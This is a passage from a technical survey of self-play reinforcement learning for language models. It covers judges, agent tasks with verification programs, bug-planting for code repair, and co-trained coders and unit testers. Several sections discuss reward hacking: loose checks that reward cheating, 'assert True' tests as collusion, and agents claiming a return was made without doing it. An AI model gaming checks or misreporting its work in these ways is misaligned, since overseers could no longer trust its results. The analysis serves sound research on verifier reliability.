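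Requiring more agreement doesn't solve the problem either. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, obtains its labels by running code, so a vote could be checked against them. The vote would have been wrong for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight attempts chose the same wrong option. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and R-Zero pushes its proposer toward harder questions.

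The strongest form of the objection doesn't fully apply to R-Zero. The theorem assumes repeated training on questions whose majority answers stay the same, and He and colleagues' experiments used fixed sets of human-written problems. R-Zero writes new questions every round and drops any on which more than seven of ten answers agree, so it doesn't keep training on one question until the solver always gives the same answer. A systematic error can still carry over from one question to the next.

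Some of He and colleagues' own results also show that voting can correct a model's most common answers as well as reinforce them. They trained a 7B model on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition without giving it the answers. Before training, the model's most common answer across 1,024 attempts had an accuracy of 50.8%. After training, its single attempts had an average accuracy of 68.1%. If training had only made the model more certain of its original majority answers, its accuracy would have ended near 50.8%, so training probably corrected some wrong majority answers.

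In another experiment, they trained on 32 problems for which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model still improved on two other sets of competition problems. Small sets seem safer, since training remained stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. R-Zero uses larger sets, though it trains on each for only 15 steps.

Voting can therefore teach a model something, but it needs an independent check when the model is often wrong. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the vote only to choose a candidate answer and requires a formal proof before rewarding it. When no proof was available, rewarding the majority answer anyway gave worse results than ordinary voting throughout, and scored 6.1 points below JURY-RL's fallback rule.

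### J-Zero trains a judge instead

A vote also needs answers that can match, so it is useless for open-ended tasks, where two good responses, such as two resignation letters, are rarely identical. J-Zero replaces the vote with a judge that scores each response between 0 and 1. The solver's reward is this score, and the proposer's reward is higher when the solver's average score is low. J-Zero also keeps R-Zero's repetition penalty and selects the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most.

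A fixed judge limits what the solver can learn, because the solver gains nothing from improvements the judge can't recognise. If the judge trained on its own preferences, it could reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of responses, using the way each response was made to decide which should be better:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has been trained to answer.
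- An answer assembled from smaller parts should beat one the solver writes in a single attempt. The proposer splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results.

For a family trip to Paris, the parts might cover flights, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. The judge then minimises the loss

L = −log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

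where J is the judge's raw score, x is the task, y⁺ is the supposedly better response, y⁻ is the other one, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The loss gets smaller as the judge scores the preferred response further above the other.

The assumed order was often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 which response in each pair was better. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer 21.1% of the time in the first round, less than half the time until the fourth round, and 70 to 80% of the time later. Training used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so about 55% of the first round's labels agreed with Claude, slightly better than chance.

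Building answers from parts can work well when a task divides cleanly. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the system labeled routes through a grid by combining solved subproblems. These labels were 99.1% correct in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, while labels from direct attempts were always wrong. A travel plan is harder to divide because a choice in one part affects the others.

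### Ten rounds of J-Zero

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with R-Zero and with G-Zero, which trains the solver on pairs of its own responses, created with hints from the proposer. The table shows the best results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Checkable tasks include mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.91 | 9.58 |
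| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero improved in all ten rounds on both checkable and open-ended tasks, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round. The version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. This fits the check on the pairs, in which the assembled answers became reliably better from the fourth round. The 8B model also improved, from 50.67 to 58.55 on checkable tasks and from 13.23 to 23.41 on open-ended ones.

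The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of how well reward models compare responses. On the benchmark's hard pairs, in which the better response has the plainer style, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. These pairs matter because a judge that rewards polished writing would train the solver to improve its style rather than its correctness.

But training the judge accounts for only part of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. With a fixed judge, J-Zero led by 3.1 points on checkable tasks and 3.7 on open-ended tasks. Training the judge increased those leads to 4.7 and 8.2. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, so J-Zero benefits from earlier preference training that R-Zero lacks. The phrase "zero data" in J-Zero's title doesn't reflect this earlier training.

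The open-ended gains also depend on grading by other language models, and they vary between tests. The 4B model's score rose from 6.2 to 28.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, but only from 2.5 to 4.8 on the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, gaining 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

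## Agents that write a task together with the program that checks it

The verifiers described so far grade text, such as a predicted output, a number or a letter. But an agent, a model that acts through software tools, is often supposed to change something, such as an order in a shop's database. An agent can write "your return is on its way" without having registered the return, so the verifier has to inspect the database, and what it should look for differs from task to task.

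A proposer for such agents therefore has to explore the environment, because it can't write a sensible task about an order it has never seen. It also has to specify how to recognise success. In Self-Challenging Agents, Zhou and colleagues give the proposer the same tools as the solver. In their retail environment, the model starts with documentation for about 15 tools and no view of the database. The proposer receives a customer's ID, looks up the customer's details and orders, and writes a task about them.

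### The four parts of a task

Zhou and colleagues call their format Code-as-Task. Each task has four parts:

- The instruction describes what the customer wants. It goes to a simulated customer, played by another copy of the model, who then talks to the agent.
- The verification function is a program that inspects the database after an attempt and returns true or false.
- The example solution is a series of tool calls that completes the task.
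- The three failure cases are tool calls that come close but get something wrong.

The system resets the database and runs all the code. It accepts the task only if the verification function returns true for the example solution and false for every failure case. Otherwise, the proposer receives the error message and can revise the task.

In one task, a customer called Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard from order #W112 and have the refund sent to her PayPal account. Slightly condensed, the verification function is:

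```python
def evaluate():
    order = get_order_details("#W112")
    return (order["return_items"][0] == "6843647669"
            and order["return_payment_method_id"] == "paypal_77")
```

The long number identifies the skateboard. The table shows four ways in which a task like this could go wrong.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Order #W112 doesn't exist | The example solution fails |
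| Check too loose | The function tests only whether the order's status is "return requested" | A failure case that returns the wrong item passes |
| Check too strict | The instruction allows a refund to PayPal or a gift card, but the function accepts only PayPal | Nothing, if the example solution uses PayPal |
| Missing information | The instruction doesn't identify the customer | Nothing, because the proposer already knows who it is |

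Failure cases catch only the mistakes the proposer thinks of. The function above, which Zhou and colleagues present as a good example, compares only the first item on the return list. An agent that returned the skateboard followed by everything else in the order would pass, unless one of the failure cases included an extra item.

A check that is too strict is harder to detect because the same model writes the function and the example solution, so both are likely to depend on the same assumption. Similarly, missing information can go undetected because the example solution can use an order number that the proposer found while exploring, even if the solver has no way to find it.

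### Most proposals fail

Zhou and colleagues measured how many of Llama-3.1-8B's proposals were still accepted when each had to include more parts. One of the researchers also read 50 attempts at the accepted retail tasks for each version and judged whether the reward was fair.

| Parts required | Proposals accepted | Main fault that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verification function | 47.7% | Impossible tasks |
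| Also an example solution | 9.5% | Checks that accepted wrong results |
| Also failure cases | 5.2% | Instructions with missing information |

Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but, through a selection effect, made loose checks more common among the tasks that remained. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals have a check that accepts almost anything, and that the example solution works for only 10 of the other 95. All 5 proposals with loose checks pass the filter, so their share rises from 5% to a third.

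Adding failure cases eliminated wrongly accepted attempts from the sample of 50, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-acceptance rate of a few percent. Many attempts still earned no reward through no fault of the agent. This does limited harm here because the main method ignores failed attempts, but under GRPO an unfair failure could make correct behaviour less likely.

The filter takes a lot of compute because it accepts only 5.2% of proposals, so getting 800 tasks requires about 15,000 proposals. Writing the retail tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 24 hours for attempting them. The filter also made the 8B model's tasks more alike, judging by the length of their example solutions. Tasks from a 70B model kept their variety, so the filter may mostly reduce variety for weak proposers.

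### What the agents learned

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained on 800 of its own tasks, using 12,000 attempts, and was tested on existing benchmark tasks from four environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt. PAE is an earlier method in which the model writes instructions without exploring first and then judges its own attempts. The last column gives results for the 8B model when it learned by imitating a 70B model's attempts at the self-written tasks.

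| Environment | Untrained | PAE | Self-Challenging | Imitating the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| Retail | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 | 28.9 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 32.2 |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounted for more than 60% of the gain. In the other three environments, the average rose from 10.6 to 16.3. The trained model still failed 87% of the retail tasks.

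The comparison with PAE suggests that the verification function matters a lot. When the 8B model imitated the 70B model, it trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the quality of the checks made no difference, and Code-as-Task beat PAE by only 2.1 points (32.2 against 30.1). When the 8B model learned from its own successes, the lead was 10.6 points. Part of that larger gap may come from the tasks, since a strong model can provide useful demonstrations even for a badly written task.

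Zhou and colleagues also tried other training algorithms on the calculation tasks. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps making new attempts as it improves, raised the score from 31.8 to 43.2, the same score as imitating the 70B model did. It was less stable, and GRPO's score fell suddenly to zero when poorly tuned.

The number of different tasks mattered more than the number of attempts at each. With only 200 tasks, extra attempts improved performance on those tasks but slightly reduced it on the benchmark. The benchmark score rose steadily only with 800 tasks. The researchers also built 800 tasks from hand-written examples and inspected them personally, and these still gave better results than the agent-written tasks.

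The skills were also narrow. One model trained on all four environments averaged 23.0, no better than the 23.5 averaged by models trained separately on each. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents had mostly learned details specific to each environment, such as asking for a customer's email address and postcode before opening the account.

### How often current models write a correct check

Llama-3.1-8B is an old and small model, so its low acceptance rate is weak evidence of what is possible now. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, most of them much newer. Each model received the instruction and environment for 222 tasks taken from existing agent benchmarks, and wrote a program to grade attempts at each task. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden attempts. Some were valid solutions that differed from the reference solution, and others were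 ordinary mistakes or deliberate efforts to fool the check.

Every model's checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. When all 19 models used the same agent software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. The averages across models varied widely by task type.

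| What the check examines | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions or the state of an environment, as in retail tasks | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

A retail task shows how a check can be too strict. A customer wanted to remove three office items from an order: a keyboard, headphones and a chair. GPT-6 Astra's program identified office items with a list of keywords that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it found only two office items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

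In the nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task, valid or not. The models could test their programs before submitting them, but often did so badly. Of 16 faulty programs that the researchers examined closely, eight had passed tests in which the model tried only solutions that the program's mistaken rule allowed. The model submitted the other eight even though no correct solution had passed during testing.

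Code-as-Task would catch many of these errors, because it requires the example solution to pass. In one batch of 222 programs from GPT-6 Astra, 76 accepted none of the valid solutions tested, 23 accepted some and 123 accepted all. Dropping the 76 would leave 146, of which 84% accept every valid solution tested. A real filter would do somewhat worse, since the model's own example solution may be wrong.

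A program that rejects everything does little damage under GRPO, since all attempts get the same score. Programs that accept only some valid solutions are more harmful, since they train the solver to avoid methods that work. Programs that check too loosely can reward cheating. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 7.4% of the deliberate attempts to fool them, and the highest rate for any model was 13.6%.

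These figures may be too pessimistic for self-play, where the proposer can choose tasks that it knows how to check. Human-made benchmarks also have faulty checks. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their 267 initial tasks because of defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of the 45, the grading software counted skipped tests as passed. Zhou and colleagues removed 40% of the airline tasks from their benchmark because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

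One remedy is to let other agents attempt a task before using it for training. *CrossEnv* (2026) keeps a task only if the reference solution passes and at least two of five independent attempts succeed. This filter can expose missing information and overly strict checks, since the agents don't know what the proposer knew. It also removes hard tasks. A sound task that agents solve in 10% of attempts has only about an 8% chance of being kept.

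*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) uses attempts by several open models, which makes shared mistakes less likely. In *HERA* (2026), the model writes the checking rules before a separate solver attempts the task, so it can't tailor them to that solver's answer.

### Making the check simpler

Another approach is to limit what the proposer has to write. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposer to write a user's request, a menu of invented tools and the correct tool call. A fixed program compares the solver's call with the correct one and gives partial credit for partial matches. The proposer earns extra reward if the correct call uses a tool on the menu and includes all the required arguments, and if the arguments' values appear in the request. The condition on values discourages requests that leave out necessary information, a flaw that Code-as-Task can't detect.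 But the tools never run, so the solver doesn't learn to deal with their results.

The paper reports that this training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8, although the five scores it lists average 47.3. The same model scored 46.1 after training on the best of four curated datasets. A 3B model gained only 4.5 points. When the proposer and solver shared one network, the 1.5B model scored only 30.4. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the two roles pulled the shared parameters in conflicting directions.

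For web agents, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to build working copies of 149 websites, each with its own database. The same model wrote tasks for these sites, along with programs that find the right answer by querying the database. For the task of finding the cheapest apartment in Columbus, for example, the program sorts the listings by price and returns the first.

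The checks were not fully reliable, even with full access to the database. In a small human evaluation, 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the checks were correct, mostly because resetting a site could change its data. Training on the copies still raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks, from 7.9% to 13.9%. A much stronger model wrote the tasks, so this is partly teaching rather than pure self-play.

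### Planting bugs in real code

Self-play SWE-RL relies on tests that already exist. Wei and colleagues start with a code repository and the software needed to run it. The proposer explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and plants a bug that makes some of them fail. It then submits five files:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `test_script.sh` | Runs the chosen tests |
| `test_files.txt` | Lists the test files to restore before grading |
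| `test_parser.py` | Converts the test output into a list of passes and failures |
| `bug_inject.diff` | Changes the code to create the bug |
| `test_weaken.diff` | Removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug |

Wei and colleagues don't tell the model which tests exist, but the test files it chooses must come from the original repository. People therefore wrote most of what the verifier relies on, while the model selects the tests and writes the scripts that run them. This should make the check more reliable than a newly invented one, but it limits the method to code that already has good tests.

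Before a bug becomes a task, the system runs a series of consistency checks:

- The listed test files must exist in the original repository and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
- The parser must correctly identify which tests passed and failed.
- Enough tests must pass on the original code.
- The bug must change a minimum number of code files.
- Enough of the passing tests must fail once the bug is in place.
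- The weakening patch must make some of those failing tests pass.
- Every changed file must contribute to the bug.

The last check is called inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests fail. The inverse version starts with the complete bug and restores one changed file at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the bug.

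Suppose the proposer takes a library for handling dates and deletes the leap-year code from one file and the time-zone code from another, causing a leap-year test and a time-zone test to fail. Restoring each file fixes the corresponding test, so the bug passes the check. If the proposer had also changed a comment in a third file, the bug would fail the check because restoring that file would fix neither test.

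The rule also excludes some real bugs. If the only failing test needed both the leap-year code and the time-zone code, restoring either file alone would not fix it, so the system would reject the bug even though both changes mattered.

### From planted bug to repair task

The system applies the bug and removes or weakens the tests as the proposer specified. It also deletes the repository's history, where the solver could otherwise find the original code.

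The solver then receives the weakening patch in reverse, which shows the missing test code as lines to add. In the date example, it would see the deleted tests for leap years and time zones and have to write code that passes them. These tests take the place of the written bug report that a programmer would normally get. Wei and colleagues avoid generated descriptions because their quality is hard to check automatically.

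When the solver finishes, the system restores the original test files and runs the test script. Any changes the solver made to those files therefore have no effect. The repair succeeds only if all the specified tests pass.

Failed repairs can become new tasks, which Wei and colleagues call higher-order bugs. Suppose the solver restores the leap-year code but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The system can use that faulty code as the starting point for another task. Such bugs resemble programmers' mistakes more closely than large deletions do, and they come from the solver's weaknesses. The system adds at most one failed repair to the original bug, because longer chains would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

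*SWE-growth* (2026) also builds new bugs from tasks the solver failed. It adds a fixed teacher model that attempts each repair with the same budget, which can show that a bug is solvable even if the solver never fixes it. Unlike Self-play SWE-RL, it starts with resolved issues and the patches developers wrote for them.

### Better results than training on human-written issues

Wei and colleagues trained a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A standard run used 512 H100 GPUs, most of them to generate attempts, and updated the model 150 times.

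The trained model scored 10.4 percentage points higher (about 52 more tasks) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, and 7.8 points higher (about 57 more tasks) on the 731 public tasks in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, while self-play specified tasks only through tests, so the improvement can't come just from practising the benchmarks' format.

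The researchers also trained the same model on issues written or curated by humans, with the matching tests, using the same repositories and training settings. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. The standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so a small lead at any one point could be noise. A lead that persists throughout training is stronger evidence, though measurements of the same run aren't independent. The experiment covers only one base model.

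Two further experiments trained the model on one role at a time. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at fixing them. Training only on repairs, using valid bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than full self-play. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that in full self-play the bugs change as the model does, and to the practice the model gets at finding tests and understanding code when it plants bugs. The repair-only experiment removed both advantages, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. Basing the proposer's reward on the solve rate made little difference.

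The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. These passed the consistency checks, but the solver learned little from them. Asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to understand the surrounding program to rebuild them. Mixing these deletions with bugs made by undoing past changes from the repository's history worked best.

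## Training a coder and a unit tester together

Self-play SWE-RL works only where a code repository already has good tests. Another group of systems trains the model both as a coder, which writes programs, and as a tester, which writes unit tests for the same problem. A unit test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give for it. The problem usually comes from an existing collection rather than from a proposer. Self-Challenging Agents also write their own checks, but they don't train the role that writes them.

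CURE, the system from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, goes through these steps for each problem:

1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 unit tests.
2. The system runs every program on every new test, and on the tests supplied with the problem.
3. Each program earns a reward equal to the number of supplied tests it passes. A program that passes all of them counts as correct.
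4. Each new test earns a reward that depends on which programs pass it.
5. The model trains on the programs and then on the tests.

The model's own tests don't affect the coder's reward, so the coder's training is ordinary RLVR. The new part is that the tester learns from the coder's correct and incorrect solutions.

### Four programs and three tests

Suppose the problem is to find the second-largest distinct value in a list. Programs A and B are correct. Program C does not remove duplicates, and program D returns the second-smallest distinct value.

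| Program | Test 1: [1, 2, 3] → 2 | Test 2: [5, 5, 3] → 3 | Test 3: [6, 6, 4, 1] → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B, correct | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C, keeps duplicates | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| D, second-smallest | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Reward for the test** | **0** | **+2** | **−1** |

The reward for a test is

R = aW − w

where W is the number of wrong programs, w is the number of wrong programs that pass the test, and a is 1 if every correct program passes and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula multiplies over all the programs, but the explanation beside it makes clear that only the correct ones should count.)

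Test 1 is valid but useless because every program passes it. Test 2 accepts both correct programs and rejects both wrong ones. Test 3 has the wrong expected output (it should be 4), so it rejects the correct programs and accepts program C, which returns the same wrong answer.

CURE then normalises the rewards within the group. With only these three tests, the advantages would be −0.27, +1.34 and −1.07, so training would slightly discourage the useless test. But if most of the other tests favoured wrong programs, a reward of zero would be above average and training would reinforce the useless test.

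Training the tester also requires the coder to write both correct and incorrect programs. If every program is correct, every test earns zero, and if none is correct, the table can't show which tests are right.

### Where the reward comes from

CURE's reward is designed for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N programs and a set of tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests. In the example, programs A, B and C tie with two passes each, but without test 3, A and B would lead.

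Take one correct program, one wrong program and one test. The correct program gains a point on the wrong one if the test is right and the wrong program fails it. It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it. In all other cases, both pass or both fail. The average change in the correct program's lead is therefore

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

where p_u is the probability that a test is right, p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

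To score a single test, CURE estimates these quantities from the table, using a for p_u and w/W for the rate at which wrong programs pass. This gives a − w/W, and multiplying by W gives the reward above.

If μ is positive, adding more independent tests brings the correct program's chance of outscoring a wrong one closer to 1. μ can be positive even when most tests are wrong. Suppose 40% of tests are right, and a wrong program passes 40% of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones. Then μ is 0.18, and with 16 independent tests the correct program outscores the wrong one about 88% of the time.

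But if wrong programs pass 50% of the wrong tests, μ falls to −0.06, and adding tests makes selection worse. This can happen when the coder and tester share the same misunderstanding.

A simpler reward would give one point to a test that all correct programs passed and zero to any other, but tests 1 and 2 would then score the same. With this reward on the 14B model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with the full reward.

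### Better tests and somewhat better code

CURE trained on 4,500 competition problems from CodeContests and their supplied tests, but used no reference programs. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that having no reference program is different from having no reference supervision. The supplied tests determine which programs are correct, and therefore which of the model's tests earn reward.

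The table gives average scores on five programming benchmarks. "Best of 16" uses 16 programs and 16 tests written by the same model.

| Model | Test accuracy | Code, one attempt | Code, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 20.3 | 32.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CURE | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
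| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 43.0 | 36.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with CURE | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 | 63.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with CURE | 78.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

Across the 7B and 14B models, CURE added an average of 5.3 percentage points to single-attempt code accuracy, 9.0 points to best-of-16 accuracy and 37.8 points to test accuracy. Qwen3-4B, which writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, gained 26 points in test accuracy but less than 2 points on either measure of code accuracy, perhaps because better tests help less when the coder is already strong.

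Best-of-16 scores depend on both the programs and the tests. To isolate the effect of the tests, the researchers kept OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the coder and changed only the tester. The best-of-16 average rose from 48.3 with GPT-4o-mini's own tests to 53.8 with tests from the CURE-trained 4B model. The same change added only 1.8 points for the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. These results show that the trained tester also helps with programs from an unrelated model.

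The researchers also used the 4B tester as a reward model, having it write the tests for grading Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during reinforcement learning. The gains were similar to those from training with the supplied tests. The researchers call this label-free, but the tester had already been trained on labelled problems. The 4B model was also much better at programming than the 14B model, scoring 64.9 against 35.8. The experiment shows that a trained tester can replace supplied tests, but not that a model can grade itself equally well.

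### Easy tests and shared mistakes

CURE's coder can't benefit from weak tests, because its reward is based on the supplied tests. The risk from weak tests is greater when a model's own tests grade its programs during training. If both roles earn reward whenever a program passes, the tester can earn reward for both by writing `assert True`, which passes whatever the program does. This is often called collusion, although it requires no intention to cheat.

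Models rarely write such blatant tests without a reward for doing so. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) found only 166 among 261,566 tests written by a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. That low rate offers limited protection, since reinforcement learning can make rare behaviour common if it earns reward.

The coder and the tester can make the same mistake whatever the reward is. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" may write both program C and test 3, which then agree, much as a majority of answers can agree on a wrong number. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models sometimes passed all their own tests on a problem they had completely failed to solve. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that two agents based on the same model may still make the same errors, because they share training data and tendencies.

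Tests can catch fewer faults when the tester reads the program first. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and compared ways of writing tests for them. Tests written before the code detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after it.

Much stronger models still have trouble checking their own work. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests in real projects. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake.

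### Training on agreement

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sol-Ver, which relies on agreement between the model's code and tests, without supplied tests or reference programs. The model also writes the problems, using snippets of open-source code for inspiration and benchmark problems as templates. This produced 103,280 problems for Llama-3.1-8B.

For each problem in Sol-Ver, the model writes several programs and a set of test inputs, then chooses the expected output for each input by majority vote. If at least one program passes all the tests, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct and trains the model to imitate them. It also uses preference training, which makes the better response in a pair more likely. The coder's pairs contain the passing program and one that failed, while the tester's contain the accepted output and a different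 prediction for the same input.

In the first round, Sol-Ver generated a program and test set that agreed for only 45% of problems. Sol-Ver also selects tests with varied outputs, because a program that always returns "true" would pass a set of tests that all expect "true".

| Measure | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Code accuracy, MBPP | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| Code accuracy, LiveCodeBench | 18.2 | 27.2 |
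| Test accuracy, MBPP | 42.7 | 51.8 |
| Test accuracy, LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 41.5 |
| Wrong programs accepted, MBPP | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Wrong programs accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.8 | 18.6 |

The abstract summarises these results as average relative gains of 19.63% in code generation and 17.49% in test generation. The raw scores are a better guide. The code figure understates the improvement on LiveCodeBench because it divides the gain there by the final score instead of the starting score. The test figure is the average reduction in wrong programs accepted, not the gain in test accuracy.

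The model's expected answers improved from round to round. In a test that required the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds, its expected answer was 3 in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, which is correct, in the third. But about three quarters of the gain in LiveCodeBench code accuracy came from the first round of imitation.

Agreement between programs and tests is less useful when the tester is weak. Before training Llama, Lin and colleagues used its own tests to choose among its programs for MBPP, and accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.0%.

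*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on existing problems by reinforcement learning, with agreement as the reward. The model writes eight programs and eight tests, and a fixed rule selects a group of programs that behave consistently on the tests. These programs earn reward. A test earns reward if a program chosen from the group passes it, and more if it catches mutants, which are slightly altered copies of a program. A test such as `assert True` catches no mutants, so it doesn't earn the extra reward.

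The table shows average code scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Code score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Coder only, on a fixed set of self-written tests | 31.1 |
| Coder only, on newly written tests | 32.9 |
| Both roles, no labels | 35.1 to 39.8, depending on the rule |
| Both roles, ten labelled problems | 42.2 |
| Both roles, ten labelled problems, no reward for catching mutants | 35.3 |
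| Both roles, reference programs and tests throughout | 43.2 |

Training the coder against an untrained tester made the coder worse. Training both helped, but most of the gain disappeared without the reward for catching mutants. This is good evidence that easy tests limit learning, even if they never become completely trivial.

The ten labelled problems let the system adjust its selection rule before every training step. Without them, the rule can become less reliable as the coder and tester change, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. With them, the system scored almost as high as it did with full supervision, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

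### Code-A1: separate models with opposed rewards

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other instead of rewarding agreement. The coder earns reward when its programs pass tests, and the tester earns reward for tests that those programs fail. Both start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model.

The coder writes eight programs for a problem. For each program, the tester reads the code and writes eight sets of five tests designed to expose its bugs. The system runs each test input through a reference solution. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system corrects it and keeps the test, but the mistake lowers the tester's reward. The system then uses the corrected tests to grade the program.

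The system also stores tests that earlier programs failed in a "Mistake Book" and reuses them until the coder passes them reliably. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on stored and new tests. The tester's reward for a set of tests is

R = αV + (1 − α)H

where V is the share of tests that were valid as written, H measures their difficulty, and α is 0.5. For a problem with no stored tests, H is the share of the new tests that the program fails. Otherwise it is

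H = ½(pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)

so tests earn more if they are harder than the stored ones.

Suppose there are no stored tests. Five valid tests that the program passes score 0.5, because V is 1 and H is 0. If only three of the five tests have the right expected output, but the program fails three of the five once the outputs are corrected, V and H are both 0.6 and the set scores 0.6. With α set to 1, the tester converged on trivial tests. With α set to 0, the reward didn't depend on predicting outputs correctly, and training became unstable.

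One trained tester exposed a bug in a program meant to find all distinct sets of three numbers with a given sum. The program had passed the supplied tests, but it returned duplicates for inputs with many repeated values. When the tester tried the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, the program returned the same triple twice.

Wang and colleagues trained on 9,688 problems. They compared Code-A1 with training on the supplied tests and with using a single model as both coder and tester. The scores are averages over three programming benchmarks.

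| Model size | Untrained | Supplied tests | One model, both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, though it led the single model by only 0.33 points at 7B. The paper calls the supplied tests human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, so the results don't clearly show an advantage over tests written by people.

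The testers' combined scores, test accuracy multiplied by the share of mutants caught, were also close. The 3B tester scored 15.29, above the untrained 7B model's 14.72, which the paper presents as evidence for adversarial training. The single 3B model also beat the untrained 7B model, with 15.09.

### Does separating the models help?

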